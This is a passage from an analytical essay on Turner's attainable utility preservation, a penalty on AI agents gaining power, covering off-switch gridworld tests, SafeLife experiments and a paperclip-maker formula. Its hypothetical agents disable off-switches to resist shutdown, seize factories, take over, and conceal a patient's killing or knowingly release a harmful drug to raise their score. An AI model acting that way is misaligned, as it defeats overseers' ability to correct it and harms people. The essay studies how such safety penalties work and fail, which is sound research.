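As in the cure example, reaching the goal ends the episode and incurs the full penalty of λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. At the default λ of 0.67 it does finish, but a penalty that has nothing to do with side effects cancels two thirds of its reward.

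The same penalty helps explain why the agent passes Correction. With rollouts, disabling the switch changes the attainable utilities by roughly their whole total, which incurs a penalty of about 0.67. Finishing adds another 0.67. The reward for reaching the goal is only 1, so the plan comes out at about −0.34 and the agent accepts shutdown. Without rollouts, disabling the switch incurs almost no penalty, and the plan is worth about 0.33. This rough calculation fits the finding that model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. It also suggests that full AUP would disable the switch if λ were below about 0.5, because only the size of the penalty deters the agent.

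Turner and colleagues took the result to mean that AUP agents are much easier to correct. In this world, though, doing nothing leads straight to shutdown, which is what makes disabling the switch look like such a large change. (Turner later revised the penalty for much more capable agents, and how that version does on the off-switch test matters for the case of the paperclip maker.)

### Why five random goals were enough

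Thirty auxiliary goals were more than the agent needed; in Options, five were enough. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because a random reward function contains no information about crates or corners. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, the designers might have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects".

A simplified calculation helps explain the result. Each random goal gives a value to every state, including those in which the crate is not in the corner. If wedging the crate there puts half of all states out of reach, the best state for any one random goal has an even chance of being among those lost. The chance that the best states for five independent goals all remain reachable is 1 in 32. An irreversible act that puts a large share of states out of reach will therefore reduce the value attainable for at least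 one goal in almost any handful.

This argument works for acts that remove a large share of the possible states. It is weaker for acts that spoil only a few states that people care about a great deal. Turner and colleagues suggested that in larger worlds, where the agent cannot see everything, designers might pick auxiliary goals related to the task. An agent that had already learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could reuse those skills as its auxiliary goals. It would then be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or damaging the widget machines.

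### Billions of states

Each gridworld had dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had released the year before. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. The eight cells around the agent otherwise stay as they are, so the agent can wreck a delicate moving pattern just by walking up to it.

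The side effect in SafeLife is damage to patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignores. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

There were four tasks. In *append-still-easy*, the agent earns reward for keeping grey cells alive on marked blue tiles. *Append-still* is the same with more green cells to avoid. *Append-spawn* adds devices that produce yellow living cells at random, so the board changes even if the agent does nothing. In *prune-still-easy*, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

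Giving every state its own random value would no longer work, because the agent would need far too much experience to learn what it could attain. The researchers instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number, which has no intended meaning, became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty applied. The researchers raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during that last phase, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to do nothing.

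The formula was also simpler. It averages the changes over the auxiliary goals and leaves out the scale:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

where n is the number of auxiliary goals, in this case 1.

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. The third, Naive, used PPO with a plain state-change penalty for each cell that differed from its initial value. The fourth, AUP_proj, replaced the trained compression with a random one. The table compares AUP with Naive and with PPO, the algorithm AUP was built on.

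| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher | less reward, also few side effects |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about equal | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| append-still | 63% | lower | less reward, fewer side effects |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

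AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by only a quarter in prune-still-easy. In append-still, which has more green cells in the way, it earned less reward than both PPO and DQN, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. DQN also eventually overtook AUP on reward in append-still-easy.

The 28 percent figure should be read with caution, because the researchers tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, the task where AUP cut side effects most. In separate runs on that task, the default settings gave 98 percent of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. The researchers also tested agents on the same boards they had trained on. Side effects tended to rise with the number of boards, but for each number, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO.

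Naive's low side-effect scores also make it look somewhat better than it is. Three of the four tasks have static boards, where Naive's penalty for cells that differ from the start is very close to what the side-effect score measures. In append-spawn, where the board changes by itself, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

Two results puzzled Turner and colleagues. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked badly. AUP also learned faster than PPO once its penalty was on, although a penalty would be expected to slow learning. They guessed that the penalty might be acting as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that happens to guide learning towards the task. If so, some of the success came from something other than preserved abilities. The random compression adds to the uncertainty,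 because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of AUP_proj in append-spawn: that it did extremely poorly, and that it matched AUP's reward while cutting side effects by 48 percent compared with PPO.

Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The penalty also shapes only an agent's final behaviour and, as Turner and colleagues warned, does not prevent serious mistakes during training.

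### What small worlds can show about large tasks

If an agent's task is to cure a disease, a power penalty must allow large changes to the world while still heavily penalizing gains in power. SafeLife gives modest evidence that a power penalty can allow such changes. Every task in it requires some change to the board, which Naive's penalty counted against the agent and AUP's mostly did not. AUP earned more reward than Naive in all four tasks, which is consistent with a power penalty interfering less with the changes a task requires than a state-change penalty does.

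The reason it did so may not extend to a cure, however. Turner and colleagues explain AUP's leniency by *reversibility*. If the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, then its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ between the two states by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

The SafeLife experiments used a discount factor (γ) of 0.97. A change that the agent can undo in five steps can therefore shift the value of an auxiliary goal by at most 4.7, while the largest possible shift is about 33. The penalty for moving a crate is small because the agent can move it back. Nobody can take back a published cure, so its penalty can be small only if arbitrary goals don't depend on whether strangers are ill, which SafeLife doesn't test.

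The experiments barely test whether AUP limits gains in power. None of these worlds contains money, equipment or influence to collect, or anyone whose resources the agent could take. The only real gain available is the extra running time in Correction. Nearly everything else the penalty had to prevent was damage, such as a wedged crate, an injured person or a broken pattern, so the tests mainly show that AUP can stop an agent from destroying options.

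A more informative experiment would give the agent a task that requires sweeping, permanent change, along with a shortcut that makes it better at nearly everything, like the house keys in the earlier example. If, over a wide range of λ, the agent completed the task without taking the shortcut, the result would directly support the argument about cures. The agents in these papers were also small. A SafeLife trial with AUP took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

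### Later theory and corrigible agents

The two experiments left a gap in the theory: AUP seemed cautious, but nobody had stated exactly what problem it solved. In his 2022 dissertation, Turner proposed an answer. An assistant acts for a while without knowing its true goal, and at some later moment a person reveals it. A restaurant is in this position before its customers arrive, since it doesn't know what they will order but can prepare for a range of dishes. If there is a fixed chance p at each step that the person reveals the goal, the assistant should act until then as if its reward were

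(1 − p) × (average reward over the plausible goals) + p × (average attainable utility over the plausible goals)

The second term is close to Turner's definition of power, and it has a plus sign, so an agent that solves this problem keeps its options open because it scores higher when it is able to pursue many goals. Turner warned that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it. When an agent has a chance to gain ability, the caution that protects vases therefore conflicts with the restraint that prevents takeovers. AUP's penalty for both increases and decreases in ability is a compromise between the two.

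Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gave AUP a narrower job. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives, with weights far enough apart that they act almost as a ranking:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting
2. keep the off-switch working
3. tell the truth
4. keep impact low, using a version of AUP
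5. do the task

The AUP term allows for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in:

Belief-AUP = (1/k) × Σ | E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i] |

Each of the k auxiliary functions u_i scores states from 0 to 1. E_b is the expected score under the agent's beliefs before it acts, and E_b′ is the expected score under its beliefs afterwards. One possible u_i is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 95 percent to 60 percent, that function adds 0.35/k to the penalty.

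Despite the shared name, Belief-AUP compares the scores of states, whereas the 2019 formula compares the most that the agent could achieve from them. Belief-AUP measures an ability only if the designers build one into u_i, as they do with people's ability to press the off-switch.

In the single-round version of Nayebi's model, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent has to learn the five objectives and gets them slightly wrong, the bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error. Obedience to the off-switch comes mainly from the top two objectives, whereas in the gridworlds a single penalty produced it, and only with rollouts and a suitable λ.

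The ranking discourages ambitious tasks. Nayebi sets the weight on impact so high that any impact above a certain small size outweighs every possible difference in task reward, which corresponds to a very large λ in the cure example. The agent would propose a cure only if doing so barely changed how well it could do on the auxiliary functions, or if every alternative changed this as much. Its decision would therefore depend on which functions the designers chose. Nayebi also lists extending the AUP signal to agents that work for hours with software tools as an unsolved problem.

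More recent papers have borrowed the idea of protecting options but changed whose options they protect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that AUP uses an extra reward to protect the agent's own future options. It proposes instead a firm constraint on harm to whoever receives the agent's care, with other objectives used only to choose among the plans that meet this constraint. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) tries to protect a supervisor's ability to intervene in groups of agents inside institutions. It asks theorists to look for impossibility results, cases where the effects people want to prohibit can't be separated from the service they need. An example would be a cure that people could obtain only by giving an agent wide control of laboratories and records.

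## A superhuman paperclip maker

The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife were not capable enough to outwit people. In 2020, Turner redesigned the penalty for an agent that is, and that can find the best available plan in any situation. Such an agent would also find any gap between what the penalty measures and what its designers intended. The standard example in AI safety is a paperclip maker whose only goal is to make more paperclips. It converts the planet into paperclips because its reward gives it no reason to stop.

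Turner began with the behaviour he wanted from a paperclip maker that avoids gaining power. It should look for modest ways to make more clips with the equipment it has, without building a string of factories or copying itself onto other computers. He tried to capture this in a formula that needs no information about human beings, and went through five versions.

### From survival to the agent's own goal

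The starting version is the gridworld formula with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on:

λ × | Q_on(s, a) − Q_on(s, ∅) | / Q_on(s, ∅)

Survival is a fairly good stand-in for power. Money, spare computers and an off-switch nobody can reach all help an agent stay on, so the formula penalizes gaining them. Turner thought this version would penalize the AI's behavior in every classic catastrophe story if the designers compared the agent's prospects after a week of waiting instead of a single step.

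The weakness is that the penalty uses the agent's ability to survive as a proxy for its power. The agent looks for plans with a high reward and a low penalty, and some of the best of these will keep its measured ability to survive constant while increasing its ability to make paperclips and to overrule people. A weak agent may never find such a plan, but a very strong one probably would. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't obviously help, because Turner expected a superintelligent agent to be able to hold its measured ability constant for random goals too.

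He therefore replaced survival with the agent's own goal, R:

λ × | Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅) | / Q_R(s, ∅)

The reasoning is that a paperclip maker would want power to make more paperclips. If it is always penalized for becoming better able to make them, it loses its motive to gain power. The agent also can't become better at making paperclips without raising its measured ability to make them, because the two are the same quantity.

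One objection is that the agent maximizes paperclips minus the penalty, and perhaps its ability to do that could increase greatly without being noticed. Turner's answer is that the penalty only subtracts, so the agent can never earn more with the penalty than it could without it. Limiting what it could earn without the penalty therefore also limits what it can earn with it. That limit may still leave room for some gain. If an agent could earn 60 without the penalty and 40 with it, the 40 could rise to 60 before the measured quantity changed. Turner flagged this gap but didn't think it mattered much.

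Krakovna, one of the researchers behind relative reachability, had a more basic objection. Random goals give some protection to things people care about, but the agent's own goal gives none. That goal is usually a poor guide to what people want, since otherwise they wouldn't need the penalty. She gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The own-goal penalty would apply when the AI read biology textbooks, which would make it better at its job, but not when it let a virus escape and cause a pandemic.

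Turner replied that he was relying on the catastrophic convergence conjecture. If it holds, penalizing the agent for gaining power to achieve its own goal is enough, and the penalty doesn't need to protect anything else. He agreed that this own-goal version would do badly in SafeLife, where the danger is clumsiness. The two designs guard against different dangers, so the success of the random-goal penalty in the small worlds isn't evidence that the own-goal penalty works.

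### Three repairs

The own-goal formula still penalizes the wrong things, and Turner made three further changes. An invented example shows what each change does. A paperclip maker has a machine that makes 1 clip per turn, a spare coil of special wire that can be made into 4 clips in one turn, and an offer of a second machine, which it can accept only this turn. Future clips count as much as present ones. The last four columns give the penalty before it is multiplied by λ.

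| Action | Clips now | Most clips later | Own goal | Ignore reward now | Rescale | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the machine | 1 | 80 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the spare coil | 4 | 77 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Buy the second machine | 0 | 90 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

Under the own-goal formula, the agent pays for running its machine, because Q_R includes the clip it makes this turn. That is a charge for doing its job. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could earn afterwards:

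λ × | V(s_a) − V(s_∅) | / Q_R(s, ∅)

V is the attainable utility for R from a given state, s_a is the state after the action, and s_∅ is the state after doing nothing. If the next state is random, V is an average over the possible next states. The penalty for running the machine now is zero, because the agent can make 80 more clips either way.

The next problem is the denominator. As the agent grows more powerful, Q_R(s, ∅) grows too, so the same gain in ability costs less and less. This is backwards if, as Turner suspected, the last small gains are the ones that require taking power from people. He divided instead by the cost of inaction, which is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step and then carrying on as well as it can:

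λ × | V(s_a) − V(s_∅) | / (V(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

In the example, the best action is worth 90 and doing nothing is worth 80, so the denominator falls from 80 to 10 and the penalty for buying the second machine is λ. If doing nothing is the best choice, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

The rescaled formula charges 0.3λ for using the coil, because the agent can make fewer clips afterwards. Turner saw no reason to keep this charge. Losses mattered when the auxiliary goals stood in for unknown human wishes, but a decline in the agent's own prospects is often a sign that it is following a cautious plan, or has used up an opportunity that comes only once. His final version therefore counts only increases:

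λ × max( V(s_a) − V(s_∅), 0 ) / (V(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

The penalty leaves the agent free to run its machine and use up its wire, but penalizes it for expanding. It also takes little compute, because the agent only needs to predict how well it can do at its main task. The only arbitrary choice left is how to define inaction. Turner thought even a randomly chosen action would work, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent.

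### The off-switch test again

Turner reported only one experiment with the final formula, using Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent resists correction only when λ is 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the earlier model-free agent. A penalty about one eighth as strong is therefore enough to make it accept shutdown.

The reason for the agent's restraint also changed. Almost all of the earlier agent's penalty came from reaching the goal. The final formula penalizes only the steps the agent takes on the way, not reaching the goal itself.

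That seems like an improvement, since finishing a task is not a gain in power, but most of the penalty now comes from walking towards a goal, which is hardly a gain in power either. Turner left open whether the formula would encourage moderate plans in richer worlds.

### A task that takes a thousand steps

The following calculation uses Turner's final formula but is not his. An agent earns a reward of 1 on its *n*th useful action and nothing before that. There are no shortcuts, and doing nothing for a step only delays the reward by one step.

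When the agent has k actions left, the most it can earn is γ^(k−1), where γ is the discount factor. A useful action leaves k − 1 to go, and doing nothing leaves k. The gain over inaction is therefore

γ^(k−2) − γ^(k−1) = γ^(k−2) × (1 − γ)

and the cost of inaction is

γ^(k−1) − γ^k = γ^(k−1) × (1 − γ)

Dividing the gain by the cost leaves 1/γ, so the agent receives a penalty of λ/γ for each step before the last. The last step has no penalty, because it gives its reward immediately and leaves nothing further to gain.

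If γ is very close to 1, the whole task is worth about 1 − (n − 1)λ. The agent finishes only if this is above zero, so λ must be below about 1/(n − 1).

| Actions needed | Agent finishes only if λ is below about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.125 |
| 101 | 0.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.001 |

The figure for nine actions equals the threshold in the off-switch test, so a route of about nine moves would be enough to explain Turner's result, whether or not the agent had to disable anything on the way.

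Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had noticed the underlying problem in 2020. He showed that if the reward depends only on the state of the world, the final formula gives every step of the best plan the same penalty. The penalty is λ/γ whether the agent crosses an empty floor, disables an off-switch or takes over a power station, provided that the action is the best one available and beats doing nothing. This happens because the numerator measures how much the action helps, the denominator measures how much the agent would lose by waiting, and for the best action these differ only by a factor of γ.

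### Power or pace

A penalty on power should depend on how much power the agent gains, but this one depends mainly on how many steps of progress the agent makes, so it comes closer to measuring pace.

A research project that takes three years shows how odd the results can be. If the agent makes one decision a day, it has about 1,095 steps to get through, and λ must be below about 0.0009. If it makes one decision a minute, it has nearly 1.6 million steps, and λ must be below about 0.0000006. The laboratory, the budget and the agent's influence are the same in both cases, and the designers have only changed how finely they divide the agent's time. (Discounting over so many steps would lower both limits further.)

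Setting λ very low for a long project weakens the penalty for large gains in power. Turner noted that the penalty for any one action is generally no more than λ. A task of 1,001 steps would need a λ of 0.001, and at that setting the penalty for an action that won the agent enormous power would be about a thousandth of the reward for finishing.

The designers could give the agent a small reward for every useful action. The agent would then have less left to earn after each one, so the penalty would disappear. This works for routine jobs, but in research the designers would have to know in advance which actions deserve a reward. Inventing a new kind of paperclip machine takes many steps that nobody would think to reward, and an agent that sticks to the steps people thought of will do little that people couldn't have planned themselves.

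The problem gets worse if the agent has a shortcut. Suppose the agent has an order for 1,000 paperclips and gets a reward of 1 when the order is complete. It can make them by hand, one per action, or spend one action seizing a factory and then make ten per action, for a total of 101 actions. By the earlier calculation, the penalty for the factory plan is about 100λ.

Filling the order by hand also incurs a penalty of about 100λ, even though the agent acquires nothing. V is always the value of the best plan from the current state, and that plan still involves seizing the factory. Each clip made by hand shortens the plan by a tenth of an action on average, so completing the order shortens it from 101 actions to 1. Working by hand also takes nearly ten times as long as using the factory. The agent seizes the factory when λ is below about 0.01 and does nothing when λ is above that, so no value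 of λ makes it fill the order by hand.

Krakovna had suspected something like this. She suggested a test world in which an agent could do nothing, put a strawberry on a plate, or do so while taking over the world. She wanted to see the agent choose the modest plan at some value of λ, rather than switch directly from inaction to takeover, as it does in the paperclip example.

The rescaling is only part of the problem. Shah also examined a version that divides by a constant, in a simple world where nothing changes unless the agent acts. There the agent is penalized for as long as it is in a state from which it could do well at its task. The penalty is proportional to how good the state is, whether the advantage comes from seized factories or from a nearly finished order. Shah compared the result to *satisficing*, in which an agent settles for a good enough score, and to *quantilization*, in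 which it picks at random from its better options. He would have preferred either of these, since both are simpler ways to restrain an agent.

Turner defended the idea behind the formula with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire him if he expands capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also thought that making ten paperclips a day was obviously different from making ten a day while controlling a conglomerate that could make millions but never does.

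Shah answered that the instruction is clear only because it names the forbidden acts. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, lengthen the working day, or switch to a steel supplier whose wire has fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Any research that brings a cure closer makes the agent more able to deliver one, so the own-goal penalty applies to the progress that people want.

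That seems to me a decisive objection to this formula, though not to penalizing power in general. A penalty on average ability across many goals can distinguish the two paperclip plans, because a factory helps with many goals and a pile of finished clips helps with few. At the end of his series, Turner gave a 65 percent probability that the own-goal penalty was the better choice for superhuman agents. Within about a year, he had come to think that penalizing average gains gave more sensible incentives, and he agreed that it was strange to penalize an agent for moving towards its objective. He still hoped that someone would find a good way to penalize an agent for becoming better at achieving its own goal.

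### Lowering the penalty until the agent is useful

The designers have to choose λ whichever ability the penalty measures. Turner's plan is to start with a prohibitively high λ and lower it. This fails if the agent comes to prefer a catastrophic plan before a useful one, or so soon afterwards that the designers lower λ too far.

To prevent this, he relied on catastrophic plans having, say, ten times the impact of acceptable ones. To see why the gap matters, suppose an acceptable plan earns 0.6 and raises the agent's power by 1 unit, while a catastrophic plan earns the maximum of 1. The acceptable plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.6. The table shows what happens as the catastrophic plan's power gain shrinks.

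| Power gain of the catastrophic plan | Acceptable plan is best when λ is between |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.044 and 0.6 |
| 2 units | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 1.5 units | no value |

With a gap of ten, the designers don't need to lower λ in small steps. They can halve it each time without skipping the safe range, because the range's upper end is more than 13 times its lower end.

If the catastrophic plan's penalty is twice the acceptable plan's, halving λ can lead to catastrophe. At λ = 0.7, both plans score below zero and the agent does nothing. When the designers lower λ to 0.35, the acceptable plan scores 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 and the catastrophic one scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the first thing the agent does is carry out the catastrophic plan. The designers would have found the safe range by taking smaller steps, but they don't know where it is or how wide.

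At 1.5 units, smaller steps don't help either. The catastrophic plan becomes worthwhile at a λ of about 0.67, before the acceptable plan does, and scores higher than it at every lower setting.

The ten-times condition also depends on how the designers score the task. The acceptable plan comes first only if the catastrophic plan's power gain is larger by a greater factor than its reward. In the example, the catastrophic plan's reward is 1.67 times as high, so a tenfold gap in power gain is more than enough. But if a paperclip maker earns one point per clip, and taking over the planet yields a million times as many clips for ten times the power gain, the takeover comes long before the acceptable plan.

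Turner assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which rules out unlimited rewards, but rescaling rewards to fit that range isn't enough. If 1 is the reward for making a planet's worth of clips, a useful day's work earns almost nothing and the same problem returns. The designers need a goal that the agent can mostly satisfy by acceptable means, such as filling an order for 1,000 clips with no credit for extra ones.

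The designers also need a safe starting point, because the guarantee concerns the ratio between two settings and doesn't identify a setting that is strong enough to begin with. Turner suggested using the impact of making a single paperclip as the unit. The designers would first allow the agent about that much impact, then increase the allowance by the same amount each time.

All of this assumes that the agent maximizes the penalized reward, which is doubtful for trained language models. It also assumes a gap between the penalties. In the paperclip order, the final own-goal formula gives about the same penalty, 100λ, for seizing the factory as for working by hand, and careful tuning can't separate the two.

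### An agent that needs no more power

Suppose the paperclip maker can already do whatever it likes. Turner worried about this case when he rescaled the penalty. He thought that even shutting a superintelligence in a box would hardly reduce what it could achieve, because its best plan would include getting out. Unless someone switched it off, its attainable utility might barely change.

The rescaling increases the penalty for a takeover that barely improves what the agent can achieve. If the agent could achieve 0.990 of the maximum after doing nothing and 0.991 after a takeover, the older denominator gives a penalty of about 0.001λ. When the takeover is the agent's best move, dividing by what the agent loses by doing nothing raises the penalty to about λ.

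The penalty doesn't cover the *use* of power that the agent already has. The spare coil in the earlier example drew no penalty under the final formula, because the agent made its clips at once and could expect less reward afterwards. The same would be true of iron ore under a city. An agent that already had the machinery to strip it out would earn reward for every clip and end each step with less material and less future reward to expect. It would incur no penalty, even though the people in the city would lose everything.

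Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that because the formula ignores immediate reward, it is safe only if an agent that cared only about its next reward would be safe. That assumption may hold for a machine that can bend one piece of wire per step, but it is much less likely to hold for a superhuman agent, which might do a great deal of damage in a single step.

The formula does penalize destructive plans whose reward comes later, but not by much. Suppose the agent already knows how to build machines that copy themselves and turn whatever they touch into paperclips. If it can release them with one action, and the clips then arrive without further effort, it incurs a penalty of about λ once. The release might even leave the agent weaker, since it may have no control over the machines and a world made of paperclips is useful for little else. A penalty on average ability that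 also counted losses would be large in this case, because nearly every other goal would become unattainable, but Turner's last repair to the formula removed that protection.

Shah raised a further difficulty about agents that predict perfectly. If such an agent follows its best plan in a world without chance, nothing unexpected happens, so its estimate of what it will achieve never changes. In that sense it never gains power, however much it acquires, and the penalty comes entirely from comparing its plan with doing nothing for a step, which it was never going to do.

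Turner replied that by power, people mean opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. A large sum of money therefore counts as power even if the agent always knew it would get it. On that view, designers should measure what an ordinary planner could do in the agent's position rather than what the agent itself could do. He offered this as an early thought and had no formula for it. At the end of his series, he estimated a 25 percent chance that any simple formula would prevent catastrophe.

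## A health assistant that harms its patient

A penalty on gaining power gives an agent no reason to avoid harm that brings it no power. A reader of Turner's posts first considered an agent that simply kills someone, but dropped the objection after noticing that the penalty covered losses of power as well as gains. Turner replied that penalizing gains alone should be enough, because an agent generally has a motive to kill only if killing brings it power. The reader then described an AI assistant that is designed to keep a person healthy but is scored on the absence of illness. Its score is highest if the person is dead, since the dead don't fall ill. Killing the patient would not make the assistant more powerful, and other people would probably respond by switching it off.

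The example generalizes to any goal that an agent can reach just by destroying things.

### Gains, losses and getting caught

Suppose a chronic illness will make the patient sick on 60 of the next 100 days. Treatment would reduce that to 20 days, and death would reduce it to none. In the table below, the score is the share of days without illness, and power is average attainable utility. Each penalty is a change in power divided by the power under inaction, before multiplying by λ. All the figures are invented.

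| Plan | Score | Power afterwards | Penalty on gains and losses | Penalty on gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the patient | 0.8 | 51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Kill the patient and get caught | 1.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kill the patient undetected | 1.0 | 49 | 0.02 | 0 |

If the designers penalize only gains in power, killing the patient scores 1.0 at every λ and treatment never scores more than 0.8. Raising λ widens the gap, because it lowers only the treatment's score.

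If the designers also penalize losses of power, the outcome depends on whether the assistant expects to get caught. A killing that leads people to switch it off scores 1 − 0.9λ, which is worse than treatment once λ is above about 0.23. Treatment beats doing nothing up to a λ of 20, so the designers have a wide range to choose from. But an undetected killing incurs no larger penalty than treatment and scores 0.2 higher at every λ. The penalty on losses therefore protects the patient only if the assistant expects her death to reduce its own power, and an assistant that is good at concealment has a reason to hide the killing rather than refrain from it.

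The own-goal formula that Turner designed for a superhuman paperclip maker does badly here too. It compares each action with the fastest route to a high score, which here is killing the patient. Suppose a dose of medicine today improves the patient's health tomorrow. One dose then gains 0.4 of a healthy day, while delaying the killing by a day loses 0.6. The formula therefore penalizes the assistant by about 0.67λ per dose, or about 66λ over the whole period, compared with a single penalty of λ for killing her.

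### Bad, but not a catastrophe

Turner accepted that such an agent might do bad things. He replied that a death like this isn't a catastrophe as he defines the word, because a catastrophe has to destroy the ability of people in general to get what they want. He compared his definition with the one in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Although the patient loses everything, her death barely affects what a stranger in another city can do.

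*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, the post in which Turner set out the idea, describes actions as making the surroundings better suited to some goals and less suited to others. The health assistant does this on a much smaller scale than a paperclip maker that took over the world, which would shape all of it towards one goal and leave nobody else able to achieve much.

This is a fair reply for an assistant with one patient. After the patient dies, people still control the assistant, and they can switch it off and correct the score. Turner relied on the same point when he argued that people could get useful work from agents with imperfect goals: if they dislike what an agent begins to do, they can stop it, because it hasn't gained power over them. The patient needs some other protection, such as a doctor who approves every prescription.

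But whether a harm counts as a catastrophe under this definition depends on how many people it affects, which is not the same as how much power the agent has. If ten million households used copies of the same assistant, each copy could kill its patient without gaining power. Turner had set aside harms that many systems cause together, but a single agent can affect as many people if its task is to produce something that everybody uses.

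### A drug that kills after fifteen years

Suppose the designers ask an agent to eliminate a common disease, and score it on the share of people free of the disease over the next ten years. The agent finds two drugs. One is safe and brings the score to 0.8. The other brings it to 0.9 but destroys the liver about fifteen years after the first dose. Whichever formula the agent publishes, ordinary factories make the drug and health ministries give it to nearly everyone. The agent's own power rises by the same small amount in both cases, say 0.05.

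The safe drug scores 0.8 − 0.05λ and the toxic one scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, so the agent prefers the toxic drug at every λ low enough for it to publish anything. In the earlier cure example, the power penalty distinguished publishing a cure from seizing the laboratories, but it can't distinguish between two cures that bring the agent the same power.

If nearly everyone takes the drug, the result is a catastrophe by Turner's definition and probably by Ord's. This could happen without the AI taking over or having a malevolent goal.

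Penalizing losses of power would help only if the agent needed living people to keep its abilities and its designers had made it look far enough ahead. If the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996 were applied per day, only about 3 parts in 10 billion of what the agent could attain would lie more than fifteen years away, so the deaths would hardly affect the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per day, 58 percent would lie more than fifteen years away, and the penalty would be large for an agent that relied on people for electricity and repairs, but not for one that could look after itself.

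Switching the agent off doesn't help either, because the harm appears years after everyone has taken the drug. Turner's reply therefore works for tasks in which mistakes show up early and affect few people, but not for developing a medicine for the whole world, which is the kind of work people would most want a capable agent to do.

If the agent doesn't know about the toxicity, the deaths are an accident, and the conjecture doesn't cover accidents because it is about optimal policies. Rohin Shah liked the conjecture partly for this reason. He thought researchers should mainly try to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes "intentionally", without trying to guarantee that no accidents occur. An agent that does know about the toxicity is a harder case for the conjecture. Killing people isn't its goal, but its score ends after ten years, so it accepts the deaths to gain an extra 0.1.

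### What the conjecture has to claim

The catastrophic convergence conjecture links unaligned goals, power and catastrophe in a single sentence. Three separate claims are involved in using it to defend a power penalty:

- **Convergence:** gaining power is part of the best plan for most goals.
- **Cause:** when an unaligned agent's best plan is catastrophic, the pursuit of power is the reason.
- **Safety:** an agent that gains no power causes no catastrophe.

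The argument for a power penalty depends on the safety claim. If convergence were false, few agents would seek power, and the penalty would seldom have anything to prevent. If convergence were true and the safety claim false, the penalty would stop many dangerous plans but still allow the toxic drug. The cause claim is the main reason to believe the safety claim.

Another reader questioned the step between them. Turner had written that if the conjecture is right and the agent has no incentive to gain power, it has no incentive to wreck other people's prospects. The reader objected that this was like inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B", which is a fallacy. Turner replied that for goals that aren't evil, the conjecture means that if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. The contrapositive is that without power-seeking, the optimal policy isn't catastrophic.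 The reader accepted this.

The logic is sound for the conjecture as Turner restated it. But the published conjecture is only that unaligned goals "tend to" have catastrophic optimal policies because of power-seeking, and a statement about tendencies has no such contrapositive. For example, even if most fatal falls in a town involve ladders, someone who stays off ladders could still die falling down the stairs.

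Suppose that 90 of 100 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and that power-seeking is the reason in 88 of those cases. The published conjecture would then be true, but a power penalty would not address the other 2 catastrophic goals. Reducing the number of catastrophic goals from 90 to 2 would still be a large improvement.

The remainder could be larger than 2, though, because the penalty makes the other 88 agents change their plans. Each now looks for the highest score it can get without gaining much power. The published conjecture doesn't guarantee that these new plans are harmless, since it describes what the agents would have done without the penalty. If 10 of the 88 chose something like the toxic drug, the total would be 12.

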